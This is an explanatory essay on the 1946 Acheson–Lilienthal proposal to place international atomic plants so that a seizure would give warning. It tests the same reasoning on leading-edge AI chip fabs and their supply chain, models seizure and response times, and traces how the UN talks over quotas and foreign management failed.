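# Siting internationally owned plants so that seizure gives warning: the 1946 atomic plan and leading-edge chip plants

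## What was the 1946 idea, and what are the plants in question?

Five consultants wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the US Secretary of State in March 1946. It proposed that an international body own every plant that could make material for atomic bombs and spread those plants among several countries. If a government then seized the plants on its own soil, other governments would see it at once. They would also still have similar plants within their own borders, so the seizure would gain little. States never adopted the plan. The same reasoning can also be tried on the factories (called fabs) that make the most advanced computer chips, including those that train and run AI models. Most of that production is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has not ruled out taking by force.

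### Why the consultants preferred ownership to inspection

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, needed an American position for the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and the committee appointed a board of consultants to do the detailed work. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the board. Its other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first bombs, and three executives, Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. The board toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and finished its report in under eight weeks. The State Department published the report as a basis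 for discussion, not as policy.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard, though it was the solution most people had in mind at the time. Under such a system, nations would keep their atomic plants, promise not to make bombs, and let inspectors in to check. The difficulty is that peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful national reactor would have to determine how the operators intended to use its output.

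That would take a great many inspectors. The board cited an estimate of 300 for a single national diffusion plant, a type of plant that enriches uranium. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. The board also doubted that enough good inspectors would come forward, because the job required people who understood the technology as well as the operators did, but gave them what the board called a "pathetically inadequate" motive. Inspection would also cause political friction, since foreign officials would constantly be questioning a country's good faith, and suspicion between countries was itself a reason for each to start a secret programme.

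The board proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments and giving it to an Atomic Development Authority, which would own and run the plants under the United Nations with an internationally recruited staff. An observer would then only have to show that a forbidden activity exists, which is much easier than showing that a permitted one has a hidden purpose. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a national mine is illegal whatever its owner says about the use of the ore, and the board described the mere opening of such a mine as a "red light". The same goes for a national enrichment plant or a national reactor of the dangerous type. Ownership would also help with staffing, since scientists who would not join a police force might well join an organisation that was developing atomic power. By doing the development itself, the Authority would learn of new techniques in time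 to recognise them in someone else's plant.

The Authority would still carry out some inspections, surveying the world's uranium deposits and visiting the reactors it licensed. For suspicious sites elsewhere, Barnard and colleagues suggested that it might ask a body such as the International Court to request access. A secret plant would give no warning until somebody found it, and the board relied on the size of the effort needed to get from mine to bomb to make such a plant hard to hide. That was reasonable in 1946, when the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used a great deal of electricity, although the board conceded that their bulk was "not a law of nature". The seizure of a plant that the Authority already ran would be far harder to miss, because its own staff would be inside.

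### What the atomic plants made

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, so that the reaction sustains itself. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can do this. But about 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, an isotope (a variety of an element with a different atomic weight) that is unsuitable for a bomb. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits readily.

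There were two ways around this. One was to separate the isotopes and raise the share of uranium-235, which is called enrichment and was done at Oak Ridge. The other was to make a new element, plutonium, which also splits readily. In reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, some of the uranium-238 absorbed a neutron and decayed in two steps into plutonium. A chemical plant then extracted the plutonium from the used fuel.

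The product of either route is close to a bomb. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants today, uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as the amount from which it cannot rule out a weapon. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into finished metal parts for a bomb:

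| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as pure compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% of the useful isotopes | 3–12 months |

These figures assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. The chapter on siting in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* covers a different interval, allowing a year or more between seizing a plant and producing enough weapons to affect a war. A state could make a single bomb much sooner from material already in store.

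The board called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium from it, or building the weapon. The Authority would therefore own or control the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants, the plutonium reactors and the stockpiles, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. The plan covered thorium because a reactor that starts with uranium can turn thorium into bomb material.

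Countries and companies would keep everything else. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and research, run small research reactors, and eventually run power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" this fuel by mixing in something that made it unfit for bombs and was hard to remove. The board thought a state that diverted the fuel from one of these power reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. The board also expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own reactors, because only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe ones.

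This boundary between safe and dangerous has only partly held up. It still holds for uranium, since the IAEA does not count uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as directly usable in a weapon. But the IAEA does count practically all plutonium as directly usable, except plutonium that contains 80% or more plutonium-238. Anyone drawing the line today would probably have to put plutonium-fuelled reactors on the dangerous side. The board expected the line to need redrawing from time to time, and made that one of the Authority's duties.

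### How companies make an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for training and running AI models. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides production into design, fabrication and packaging. A different company usually does each step.

Designers work out the circuit in specialised software, simulate it and check it for errors. This work takes a year or longer for the most advanced chips. They design for one manufacturing process, using technical files that the fab supplies, so a fab with a different process cannot simply take over the finished design.

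Fabrication starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimetres across. Machines deposit a layer of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and project a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and a photomask, which works like a stencil. Developing the photoresist opens gaps in it, and other machines etch away the material under those gaps. Further steps implant substances that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean it. The fab repeats this cycle over hundreds of steps, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring above them. Because a speck of dirt or a misaligned layer can ruin a chip, much of the skill lies in keeping the yield, the share of chips without defects, high enough to make money.

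The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. No lamp or laser can produce this light directly. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, each machine fires laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin, up to 60,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, each with more than 100 layers, which ASML developed with the optics firm ZEISS. The first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light. ASML took another eight years to reach 250 watts, which made volume production possible.

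A fab that has bought such a machine still depends on the seller. ASML's engineers work in shifts around the clock to keep the machines running. In Arizona they solve about 95% of problems locally and turn to a regional network for the rest. ASML buys about 80% of what goes into its products, and its *Strategic report* for 2025 puts the number of its suppliers at 5,100. Lithography is only one of the steps in making a chip. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines for etching and deposition. Four other Japanese firms supply materials, with Shin-Etsu and SUMCO making silicon wafers and JSR and TOK making photoresist. Companies such as Linde and Air Liquide supply the gases.

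A machine cuts the fab's finished wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. To become part of an accelerator, a die needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the die so that data can reach it quickly. Joining the two takes advanced packaging. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) to combine the processor of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator with six stacks of memory.

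Epoch AI, a research group, treats logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging as three essential inputs to a frontier AI chip. It estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. So the fabs, which get most of the political attention, were not the main limit on AI chip output that year. Fabs make the dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and packaging follows about 8 weeks before it ships.

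Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometres, though the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. Epoch AI counted the 3- to 5-nanometre processes as advanced because the main AI accelerators of 2025 used them. The 2-nanometre generation has since entered volume production, so in late 2026 "leading-edge" reasonably covers processes of 5 nanometres and below.

### Duplicated plants and a divided chain

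Suppose three villages each have a complete bakery. A thief who seizes one gets bread, and the other two villages keep baking. Now suppose one village mills the flour, another makes the yeast, and the third has the only oven. A thief who seizes the oven can bake until the flour and yeast run out, and then nobody has bread, including the thief. The complete bakeries are duplicated plants, each of which can do the whole job alone. The mill, yeast works and oven form a divided chain, which stops if any step is lost.

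The 1946 plan by Barnard and colleagues relied on placing similar plants and stockpiles in several countries, so that no country would depend on what another had seized. Mines have to be where the ore is, but the Authority could at least distribute the stockpiles.

The supply chain for AI chips is mostly divided among different companies. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI accelerators, owns no fabs. Companies such as TSMC and Samsung make its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory, and other contractors assemble and test its products. Having three memory suppliers provides some duplication, but it is limited elsewhere. A Samsung fab can't use a design made for TSMC's process without changes to it, and all leading-edge fabs get their EUV machines from ASML. A new fab in another country would duplicate only one link in the chain.

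The comparison with 1946 is weakest on what a state would gain by seizing a plant. A state that seized an enrichment plant and the uranium stored there could make bomb material for as long as it had uranium, electricity and people to run the plant. A seized fab would produce chips only while foreign suppliers kept sending chemicals, spare parts and engineers, and the state would still need memory and packaging to turn the dies into accelerators. The quantities are also very different. A few kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a weapon, whereas OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 accelerators to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and Grunewald and Phenicie describe plans for a supercomputer with 400,000 newer ones.

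The legal position also differs. Today's leading-edge fabs belong to companies, not an international authority, and are subject to the laws of the countries where they stand. Several governments pay companies to build more. A new fab under national control is therefore ordinary business and wouldn't give the kind of warning that the board wanted from a national uranium mine. Only seizing an existing fab from its owner could serve as a warning.

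## How was spreading the plants meant to make seizure visible and useless?

An internationally owned enrichment plant still has to stand in some country, and that country's army can seize it. In the chapter on organisation and policy in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board of consultants accepted this and relied on the siting of the plants to make seizure unrewarding. The board wanted a "strategic balance", a distribution of plants and stockpiles in which no state gains a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

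### Why location mattered more than guards

In early 1946 the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States. Other governments could either trust American intentions or start secret atomic programmes of their own. The board thought a government that feared the United States would feel safer only when the Authority ran similar plants on that government's soil. Spreading the plants would therefore be useful even if nobody ever seized one, because it would remove one motive for a secret programme.

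The board expected that the Authority's charter, the treaty setting it up, would need a systematic plan for locating the plants and stockpiles. The plan would protect countries against a sudden seizure and against the partial or complete collapse of the Authority or the United Nations. A collapse might leave nobody to give orders, but the plants would already be in the right countries.

The production plants would go to countries chosen on strategic grounds. These plants would generate a lot of power as a by-product, so a country short of coal and rivers might have a good economic claim to one. But the board thought that siting them on economic grounds would upset the strategic balance, so it gave economics a smaller role. A chosen country could decide where to put the plant within its borders, and could take the electricity as it left the plant and distribute it as it liked. Only the safer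 power reactors, which would run on denatured fuel, would go to countries on economic grounds, perhaps through competitive bids.

Spreading the plants for balance is in some tension with another of the board's ideas. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests, in its chapter on the Authority's functions, that the Authority could take account of political and social conditions that might make a site hard to control. But a country that other governments distrust may be both a hard place to control a plant and the place where one is most needed for the balance. The board said such questions were not easy and left them to the negotiations.

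The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country around them. The board thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". The real protection would be the similar plants in other countries, so that a seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". But those plants would cancel the seizer's gain only if the governments there took them over and used them.

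### The danger signal and the year that followed

With the Authority's staff inside the plant, a seizure would be obvious. The board called it an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal" and thought clear, simple signals were extremely important because they would affect public opinion. Voters might not accept the risk of a confrontation over a discrepancy in a plant's accounts, but they might accept it if a government had thrown the Authority out of an enrichment plant.

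The signal also had to come early enough, and how early depends on two intervals. Conversion time runs from the seizure of a plant until the seizing state has enough of its product to matter militarily. Response time is how long other states need to notice the seizure, agree on what it means and act. An obvious signal helps them notice sooner, but they still have to agree and act. The board's "year or more" estimated the conversion time.

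Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, equates this requirement with what specialists now call timely warning, which means that an alarm must come early enough for other countries to intervene before the diverted material becomes a working bomb. This test is stricter than the board's year, which ended only when the seizer had enough weapons to affect a war.

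### How the board hoped to lengthen the conversion time

The board wanted stocks of bomb material to be as small as sensible economics and engineering allowed. A state that seizes finished plutonium skips the slow work of producing it and only has to make the weapon, which could take days or weeks by the IAEA's figures.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which took up the American plan, ranked the dangers in the same way. Its *Report to the Security Council* (1946) puts the seizure of concentrated nuclear fuel first, because the fuel could be made into weapons most quickly and in fairly small plants. The seizure of plants that produce the fuel comes next. A seized mine would help only a state that also had a plant that could turn the ore into nuclear fuel. The Commission wanted the Authority to schedule the stages of production so that little material was ever in storage or in transit.

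It also gave a somewhat different reason for dispersal, which was that a single seizure would be less likely to capture a large quantity if plants and stocks were widely spread. On that reasoning, many small plants are better than a few large ones, whichever countries they are in. For the board's purposes, the countries most likely to oppose a seizer would also need plants of their own.

Any stocks the Authority did keep should, as far as practicable, be denatured or too dilute for bombs. A denaturant is another isotope of the same element. For uranium-235 it is uranium-238, and for plutonium it is chiefly plutonium-240, a heavier isotope that builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. Isotopes of one element have the same chemical properties, so an ordinary chemical plant cannot separate them. Whoever seized the stocks would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though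 a smaller one would do.

The design of the plants could add further delay. For the power reactors that countries would run under licence, the board suggested leaving no place to insert uranium or thorium, which a working reactor can turn into bomb material. Designers could make iron or lead parts of the structure impossible to remove, so that nobody could replace them with uranium. According to the chapter on safe and dangerous activities in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a state that wanted bombs from such a reactor would have to shut it down, clean the radioactive waste products out of the fuel, remove the denaturant and build a weapons plant.

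The production plants, which the Authority was going to spread around the world, were much harder to make safe. The board asked for designs "as little dangerous as possible" but did not describe one. It suggested that the Authority might choose an enrichment method partly because it was easy to control.

### The correction on denaturing

After the State Department published the board's report on 28 March 1946, some of the public discussion credited denaturing with more than the board had claimed. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, gathered a group from the project to assess how much safety denaturing offered. Twelve people signed the group's statement, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, two of the board's five members. The State Department released it on 9 April as a comment on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

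They wrote that denaturing alone could not make a control system safe. A state with no separation plant would probably need one to three years to build one and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A state with a plant ready to run would need only months. They thought it unwise to count on denaturing for even a year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They added that a state could still make weapons from some denatured materials, though much less effective ones.

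The point about existing separation plants is a problem for the siting plan, because the Authority planned to put separation plants in several countries. A host that seized one would have, at least for uranium, the type of equipment needed to remove the denaturant. Denaturing would therefore protect less against the hosts of dangerous plants than against countries that had only power reactors. The Authority could have kept its enrichment plants and its stocks of denatured uranium in different countries, but then a country that wanted to match one that had seized a plant might also lack something it needed.

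Denatured plutonium turned out to be less of an obstacle than the board had hoped. Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons spontaneously, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken a simple bomb's explosion. Nuclear Policy 101 reports that scientists advising the board already knew of designs that might overcome this, including bombs with hollow cores, and that tests in the late 1940s proved such designs worked. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors can produce explosions of several kilotons or more.

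### What Baruch changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented an American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the idea of dispersal, proposing in the fifth of his fourteen points that the dangerous activities be distributed throughout the world and that stockpiles not be centralised. He also kept the board's idea that any dangerous work outside the Authority would itself be a warning, but he put much more weight on punishment.

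In the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, Baruch listed five violations for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance. The third was seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed. The others were possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, wilfully interfering with the Authority's work, and running dangerous projects without its licence.

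Under the list, a government would commit seizure by taking over a licensed power reactor as well as an enrichment plant. Obstructing the Authority's staff would be a violation even if the government had not yet taken over anything. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission defined seizure as openly removing declared peaceful activities from the effective authority of the international agency. That definition would cover a legal order as well as an occupation by troops, provided the agency actually lost control.

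Baruch wanted the penalties settled before any seizure because he thought there would be no time to settle them afterwards. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the delegates. If the treaty already named the offence and the punishment, governments would not have to argue about how serious a seizure was. For the same reason, he demanded that no great power be able to veto the punishment, which caused a long dispute with the Soviet Union. According to Nuclear Policy 101, Baruch found the board's approach to enforcement too crude because it relied in every case on individual states going to war.

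Fixed penalties could save time, but somebody would still have to impose them on a state that was making atomic bombs. The UN Atomic Energy Commission concluded that the main questions about seizure were political and that no technical measure was likely to stop a nation determined on aggression, though it thought technical measures could reduce the military advantage. It listed for further study whether to provide for damaging or destroying plants before anyone could seize them. This would deny the seizer a plant, whereas a strategic balance lets the seizer have the plant and relies on other countries having plants too.

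Baruch was also more cautious than the board about time. He said a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. Once the basic knowledge was widespread and the Authority had plants in several countries, a state that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Both estimates could be right, because the board's "year or more" was for weapons in quantity and Baruch's 12 months was for a single bomb. Baruch presumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb.

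His figures also show a drawback of dispersal. A plant that reassures its host also gives that host a shorter route to a bomb than it would have had without the plan. In the chapter on the transition in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board conceded that any plan of international control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly. It accepted this because it thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years in any case.

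Secret preparation is a serious problem because the most useful kind is also the hardest to detect. The UN Atomic Energy Commission thought that mines, reactors and separation plants had features that would help reveal them. It considered a hidden bomb factory almost impossible to detect, because such a factory is small and has no distinctive features. A host could therefore design a weapon and equip a workshop in secret while the Authority openly ran the large plant that made the material, so much of the work would be done before the seizure.

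### A model with three hosts

The numbers in the following model are invented, although the conversion time of 12 months is in line with the estimates of 1946. Three countries each host one plant. Each plant takes 12 months to convert and then makes one unit of weapons a month. There are no ready stocks, and nobody attacks or recaptures a plant. One country seizes its plant at month 0 and starts converting it. The other two need 2 months to respond, so they start converting theirs at month 2.

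The seizer begins production at month 12 and makes 1 unit a month. The other two begin at month 14, when the seizer has 2 units, its largest lead. Together they make 2 units a month, so the lead shrinks by one unit a month. At month 16 both sides have 4 units, and after that the seizer is behind.

Now suppose secret preparation has cut the seizer's conversion time to 6 months. The seizer has 8 units when the others begin production at month 14. The others don't catch up until month 22, when both sides have 16.

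In another case the seizer needs the full 12 months but captures a neighbour's plant on the first day. It then makes 2 units a month, while the one remaining host makes 1. The seizer is 4 units ahead at month 14, and its lead grows by a unit every month after that.

A short formula covers the cases where the seizer holds one plant, both other hosts respond and there are no stocks. Let *r* be the response time, *c* the conversion time of the other two hosts and *s* the seizer's conversion time, all in months. At month *t*, once everyone is producing, the seizer has *t* − *s* units and the others together have 2(*t* − *r* − *c*). The seizer's lead peaks at *r* + *c* − *s* units, when the others start producing. They catch up at month 2(*r* + *c*) − *s*.

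| Case | Seizer's production begins | Largest lead | Others catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Month 12 | 2 units | Month 16 |
| The others take 6 months to respond | Month 12 | 6 units | Month 24 |
| Conversion takes everyone 24 months | Month 24 | 2 units | Month 28 |
| Secret preparation cuts the seizer's conversion to 6 months | Month 6 | 8 units | Month 22 |
| The seizer finds 5 finished units, and the others have none | Month 12 | 7 units | Month 21 |
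| Only one other host converts its plant | Month 12 | 2 units | Never |
| The seizer captures a second plant | Month 12 | Keeps growing | Never |

Each month that the other hosts delay their response adds one unit to the seizer's lead and two months to the time they need to catch up. This supports Baruch's wish to settle as much as possible beforehand.

If denaturing and better design raise the conversion time from 12 months to 24 for everyone, the seizer's largest lead is still 2 units, but it comes a year later. The extra year is valuable if other countries use it to negotiate, for example, or to attack the plant with ordinary weapons. But if the seizer has found a way round the obstacle, the delay puts the other hosts at a disadvantage. If they need 24 months while the seizer, with a hidden separation plant, needs only 6, its lead reaches 20 units and the others do not catch up until month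 46. The scientists' April warning about existing separation plants is therefore even more serious for a plan that depends on other countries catching up.

Ready stocks are dangerous even if the Authority divides them equally. Suppose each of the three hosts has 5 finished units on its soil. The seizer can take its 5 on the first day, while the others have none until they respond at month 2 and take theirs. Equal division keeps them from staying behind for long, but the seizer might use its weapons before they respond. The only way to reduce that danger is to keep the stocks small. In practice the Authority would have held material rather than finished weapons, which would give the others some time, but perhaps only days or weeks.

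Capturing a second plant ruins the balance because the seizer then controls more plants than its opponents. The board's siting chapter considers only plants on the seizer's own territory. But in 1940 Germany overran France, Belgium and the Netherlands in about six weeks. A plant in a weak country might therefore effectively belong to a neighbour with a strong army. More hosts would help because, with five, a seizer that captured a second plant would still face three others, and they would catch up at month 18. But each additional host is another government that might seize a plant.

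How much a two-month lead matters depends on what one believes about atomic war. In the first case, the seizer is the only country with atomic weapons from month 12 to month 14. With secret preparation, it is the only one from month 6 to month 14. Nuclear Policy 101 traces the fear of such a period to wartime studies by scientists on the bomb project. One of these, the Jeffries Report, compared nuclear-armed states to two men with machine guns in one room, where whoever attacks is sure to win. If that is right, even a short monopoly could be decisive.

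The economist Jacob Viner disputed the assumption in November 1945. The lecture notes support his view on the grounds that a country with dispersed and well-protected forces could survive a small attack and strike back. This objection is good once both sides have bombs, but it is weaker during the seizer's monopoly, when the other hosts would have only their ordinary forces to strike back with.

### Why the other hosts would have to rearm

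In all these cases, the other hosts catch up only if they make atomic weapons themselves. If one of them refuses, the remaining host makes as much each month as the seizer and stays 2 units behind. Even if both convert their plants, neither catches up alone. At month 16 in the first case, the seizer has 4 units and each of the others has 2, so the two have to be allies, or at least trust each other enough to count their weapons together.

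In its chapter on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that a seizure would leave other nations able to act against it "either alone or in concert". It told its American readers that the danger signals would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". The plan was meant to take atomic weapons out of national hands, but if it failed, it relied on several nations making them again. The board presumably hoped this prospect would deter anyone from seizing a plant.

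Nuclear Policy 101 interprets the plan more strongly, saying that the states under most threat could arm themselves from the Authority's plants in their region and that the other aggrieved states would be expected to declare war. The siting chapter refers more generally to other nations taking all possible measures of defence. That wording left each government free to decide what to do, and a state considering seizure might reasonably bet that some would do nothing.

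The response would also be hard to fit into a treaty. A host that takes over the Authority's plant to answer a seizure elsewhere is itself seizing a plant, and Baruch's list of violations made no exception for this. The treaty would have had to specify who could authorise it. In the first weeks it might be difficult to tell a government answering a seizure from one using a rumour of seizure as an excuse. A host would risk starting the race itself if it acted on a false alarm, or giving a real seizer a longer lead if it waited for certainty.

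Countries without a plant would not have this choice. In the siting chapter, the board promised that none of the "major powers" would need to feel insecure. A smaller country would have to hope that a friendly country with a plant would rearm and protect it.

There would also have been no balance at the beginning, because all the large plants would have been in the United States until the Authority built others elsewhere. The board reassured Americans that this would leave their country in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition. Other governments had reason to find this less reassuring, since for some years the United States could have openly taken back the plants on its own soil, and no other country would have had comparable plants to seize in response.

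## Why was the distribution of plants never agreed?

Delegates to the UN Atomic Energy Commission argued about international control for three years without settling which countries would host the plants. The United States and its supporters wanted an international agency to own and run the dangerous plants wherever they stood. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign managers on its soil, or let a majority it expected to be hostile decide which plants went where. The Commission did work out a system of quotas for sharing atomic activities among countries. In August 1947 the Soviet delegate showed some interest in it, but the other members decided to move on.

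### Location in the talks of 1946

The UN Atomic Energy Commission began with twelve members, the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada, and decided by majority vote. According to its first report, the General Assembly had told it to work in separate stages. Each stage was supposed to build enough confidence for the next.

In July 1946 the American delegation followed up Baruch's speech with Memorandum No. 1, which described the proposed Authority and the subjects that a treaty would have to cover. One of these was the "strategic location" of the Authority's property, and the Americans left the siting for the treaty to settle. Judging by the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949), other subjects in the American proposal included the Authority's finances, the prices and quotas for the materials it would sell or lease,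 and compensation for what it acquired.

The talks soon turned to other matters. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. The sociologist Edward Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), noted that Gromyko was ready by then to argue about the veto but not the substance of the American plan. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the plan as a whole and in its parts. The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to steer the discussion towards technical questions, where agreement seemed more likely. The Soviet delegation joined a unanimous report that control along American lines was technically feasible, but scientists could not decide on technical grounds which governments should have an enrichment plant.

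A fair division also depended on facts that governments were reluctant to share. In October 1946 the delegates discussed a world inventory of uranium and thorium deposits. A Soviet delegate said his country could easily take part because the state owned its minerals. The others asked whether an international body would carry out the survey, and Gromyko eventually replied that national control was enough. It would have been hard to set a country's fair share of mining if only its own government knew how much ore it had.

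### The quota system of 1947

In 1947 the Commission's Committee 2 worked on the details of a control system. Its programme included the principles for locating dangerous activities and stockpiles in different countries. The committee's working papers became the basis of the Commission's Second Report, dated 11 September 1947.

Shils describes the quota system in these papers as a geographical apportionment of atomic activities. The index compiled by the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission has entries for quotas on mining uranium and thorium and on producing and stockpiling nuclear fuel. It cross-references "strategic distribution" to the entry on nuclear fuel, which also covers seizure. The fuel quotas therefore seem to have been the Commission's version of the board's strategic balance. Quotas came up in six of the seven Committee 2 meetings that the Second Report covers.

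Mining quotas raised a different problem. Uranium deposits cannot be moved, so a quota could only limit how much each country mined. These limits would still have mattered for security, because a country that exhausted its ore early would have had little left to mine if the system later collapsed.

Under the majority's plan, the treaty would set principles that the agency had to follow. This would have limited the agency's discretion, but someone would still have had to decide how many tonnes of ore and which sites those principles required. A treaty that fixed every share in advance would have protected a government that expected to be outvoted, but it would have become outdated as prospectors found new deposits and engineers built better plants. An agency with more freedom could have adapted, but only governments that trusted it would have agreed to that.

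Gromyko first attacked the working papers as no basis for a solution. In August 1947, he began to argue that they had points in common with the Soviet proposals of 11 June, which relied on inspection. According to Shils, he also tentatively approved of the quota system, or at least showed interest in it. The majority did not take this up and adopted a Canadian resolution that the Soviet proposals were not an adequate basis for developing a control system. Shils dates the resolution's adoption to 11 August, but the Commission's index gives 15 August.

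Shils thought that the majority should have explored the offer even though it would probably have come to nothing. He attributed the refusal to exasperation with Gromyko's reversals. The Americans had also already been considering another course. In a June 1947 telegram, Frederick Osborn (1947), the deputy American delegate, suggested that the Commission might have to send the Security Council two rival plans. He hoped that a public comparison would eventually force the Soviet Union to change its position. That hope gave the delegation less reason to look for common ground.

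There was also reason to doubt how serious the Soviet interest in quotas was. On 5 September Gromyko answered a set of British questions in writing. His answers listed the methods of control that his government would accept, including inspection, accounting and recommendations to the Security Council, but omitted quotas. Shils took the omission as a sign of slipshod policy-making in Moscow. But Gromyko brought up quotas again when he attacked the Second Report, and in late 1948 another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, argued in the General Assembly that quotas for raw materials and atomic fuel could break the deadlock.

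By then, at least, the two sides meant different things by a quota. The majority meant a country's share of the work that the agency would own and run. Vyshinsky wanted quotas instead of international ownership, with each state presumably keeping its own plants and staying within an agreed limit.

Soviet quotas might have spread the plants among countries, but they would not have provided the board's danger signal. Suppose a country's quota allows it one enrichment plant. If the agency runs the plant, the government has to remove the agency's staff before it can make bomb material, and other countries will notice. If the government already runs the plant, it has nothing to seize. It can produce more than its quota or divert part of what it produces, and inspectors have to find the difference in the accounts. Shils pointed out that measurements of material in extraction and separation plants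 were too uncertain for inspectors to do this reliably, because the accounts could balance even if some material was missing.

### Foreign managers and a hostile majority

For a few weeks early in 1947 the Soviet Union appeared to accept international management. On 18 February Gromyko submitted twelve amendments to the Commission's first report. In one, he demanded that an international body inspect, supervise and manage all existing plants for finished nuclear fuel as soon as a treaty came into force. In practice this meant the American plants. On 5 March he called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and ten days later he changed the amendment.

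Shils thought instructions from Moscow had arrived late. It is also possible that Soviet leaders liked the idea of foreign managers at Oak Ridge and then realised that the same rule would bring foreign managers to the Soviet Union.

Gromyko's objection was partly about votes. According to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he told the Security Council in March 1947 that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet Union could not count on that majority's goodwill. He had some reason to worry, because a majority in the twelve-member Commission was seven votes and the Soviet Union could usually rely only on its own and Poland's. The new agency might have had different voting rules, but the Soviet Union had little reason to expect many more supporters there.

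He returned to the subject in June 1948, in a speech recorded in the United Nations Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He objected to the agency's owning and managing plants, and to its power to decide whether a country could build plants for atomic energy. He said that the Soviet government would not place its economy, or any branch of it, under foreign control, and he called the proposed agency an obedient tool of American industrialists and financiers. That description was propaganda, but the plan did give the agency the licensing power he objected to. A body that can refuse a country a power plant has considerable influence over its economy, even if it uses that power only to preserve a strategic balance.

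Equal shares would not have solved the problem of votes, because a distribution that reassured one side would have alarmed the other. One plant for each of the five permanent members of the Security Council would look balanced only if each country stood alone. In 1947 the Soviet Union would have counted four plants in the hands of the United States, Britain, France and Nationalist China, and one in its own. To balance the two sides, it would have needed four plants as well. Under the assumptions of the three-host model, with 12 months for conversion and 2 months for the others to respond, a Soviet seizure of four plants would then have produced a lead of 8 units by month 14. The other four hosts, with four plants among them, would have matched Soviet output from then on but never closed the gap.

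The board had also assumed that a government afraid of the United States would feel safer with one of the Authority's plants on its territory. The Soviet government seems to have been more afraid of the foreigners who would staff it. Shils thought that it saw keeping foreign observers out as one of its most important defences, and that it feared both what foreigners might learn and what Soviet citizens might learn from them. Vyshinsky argued in 1948 that the majority's plan would give American commanders a map of military targets in the Soviet Union. An enrichment plant needs a lot of electricity and heavy equipment, so its foreign managers would inevitably learn something about the industry around it.

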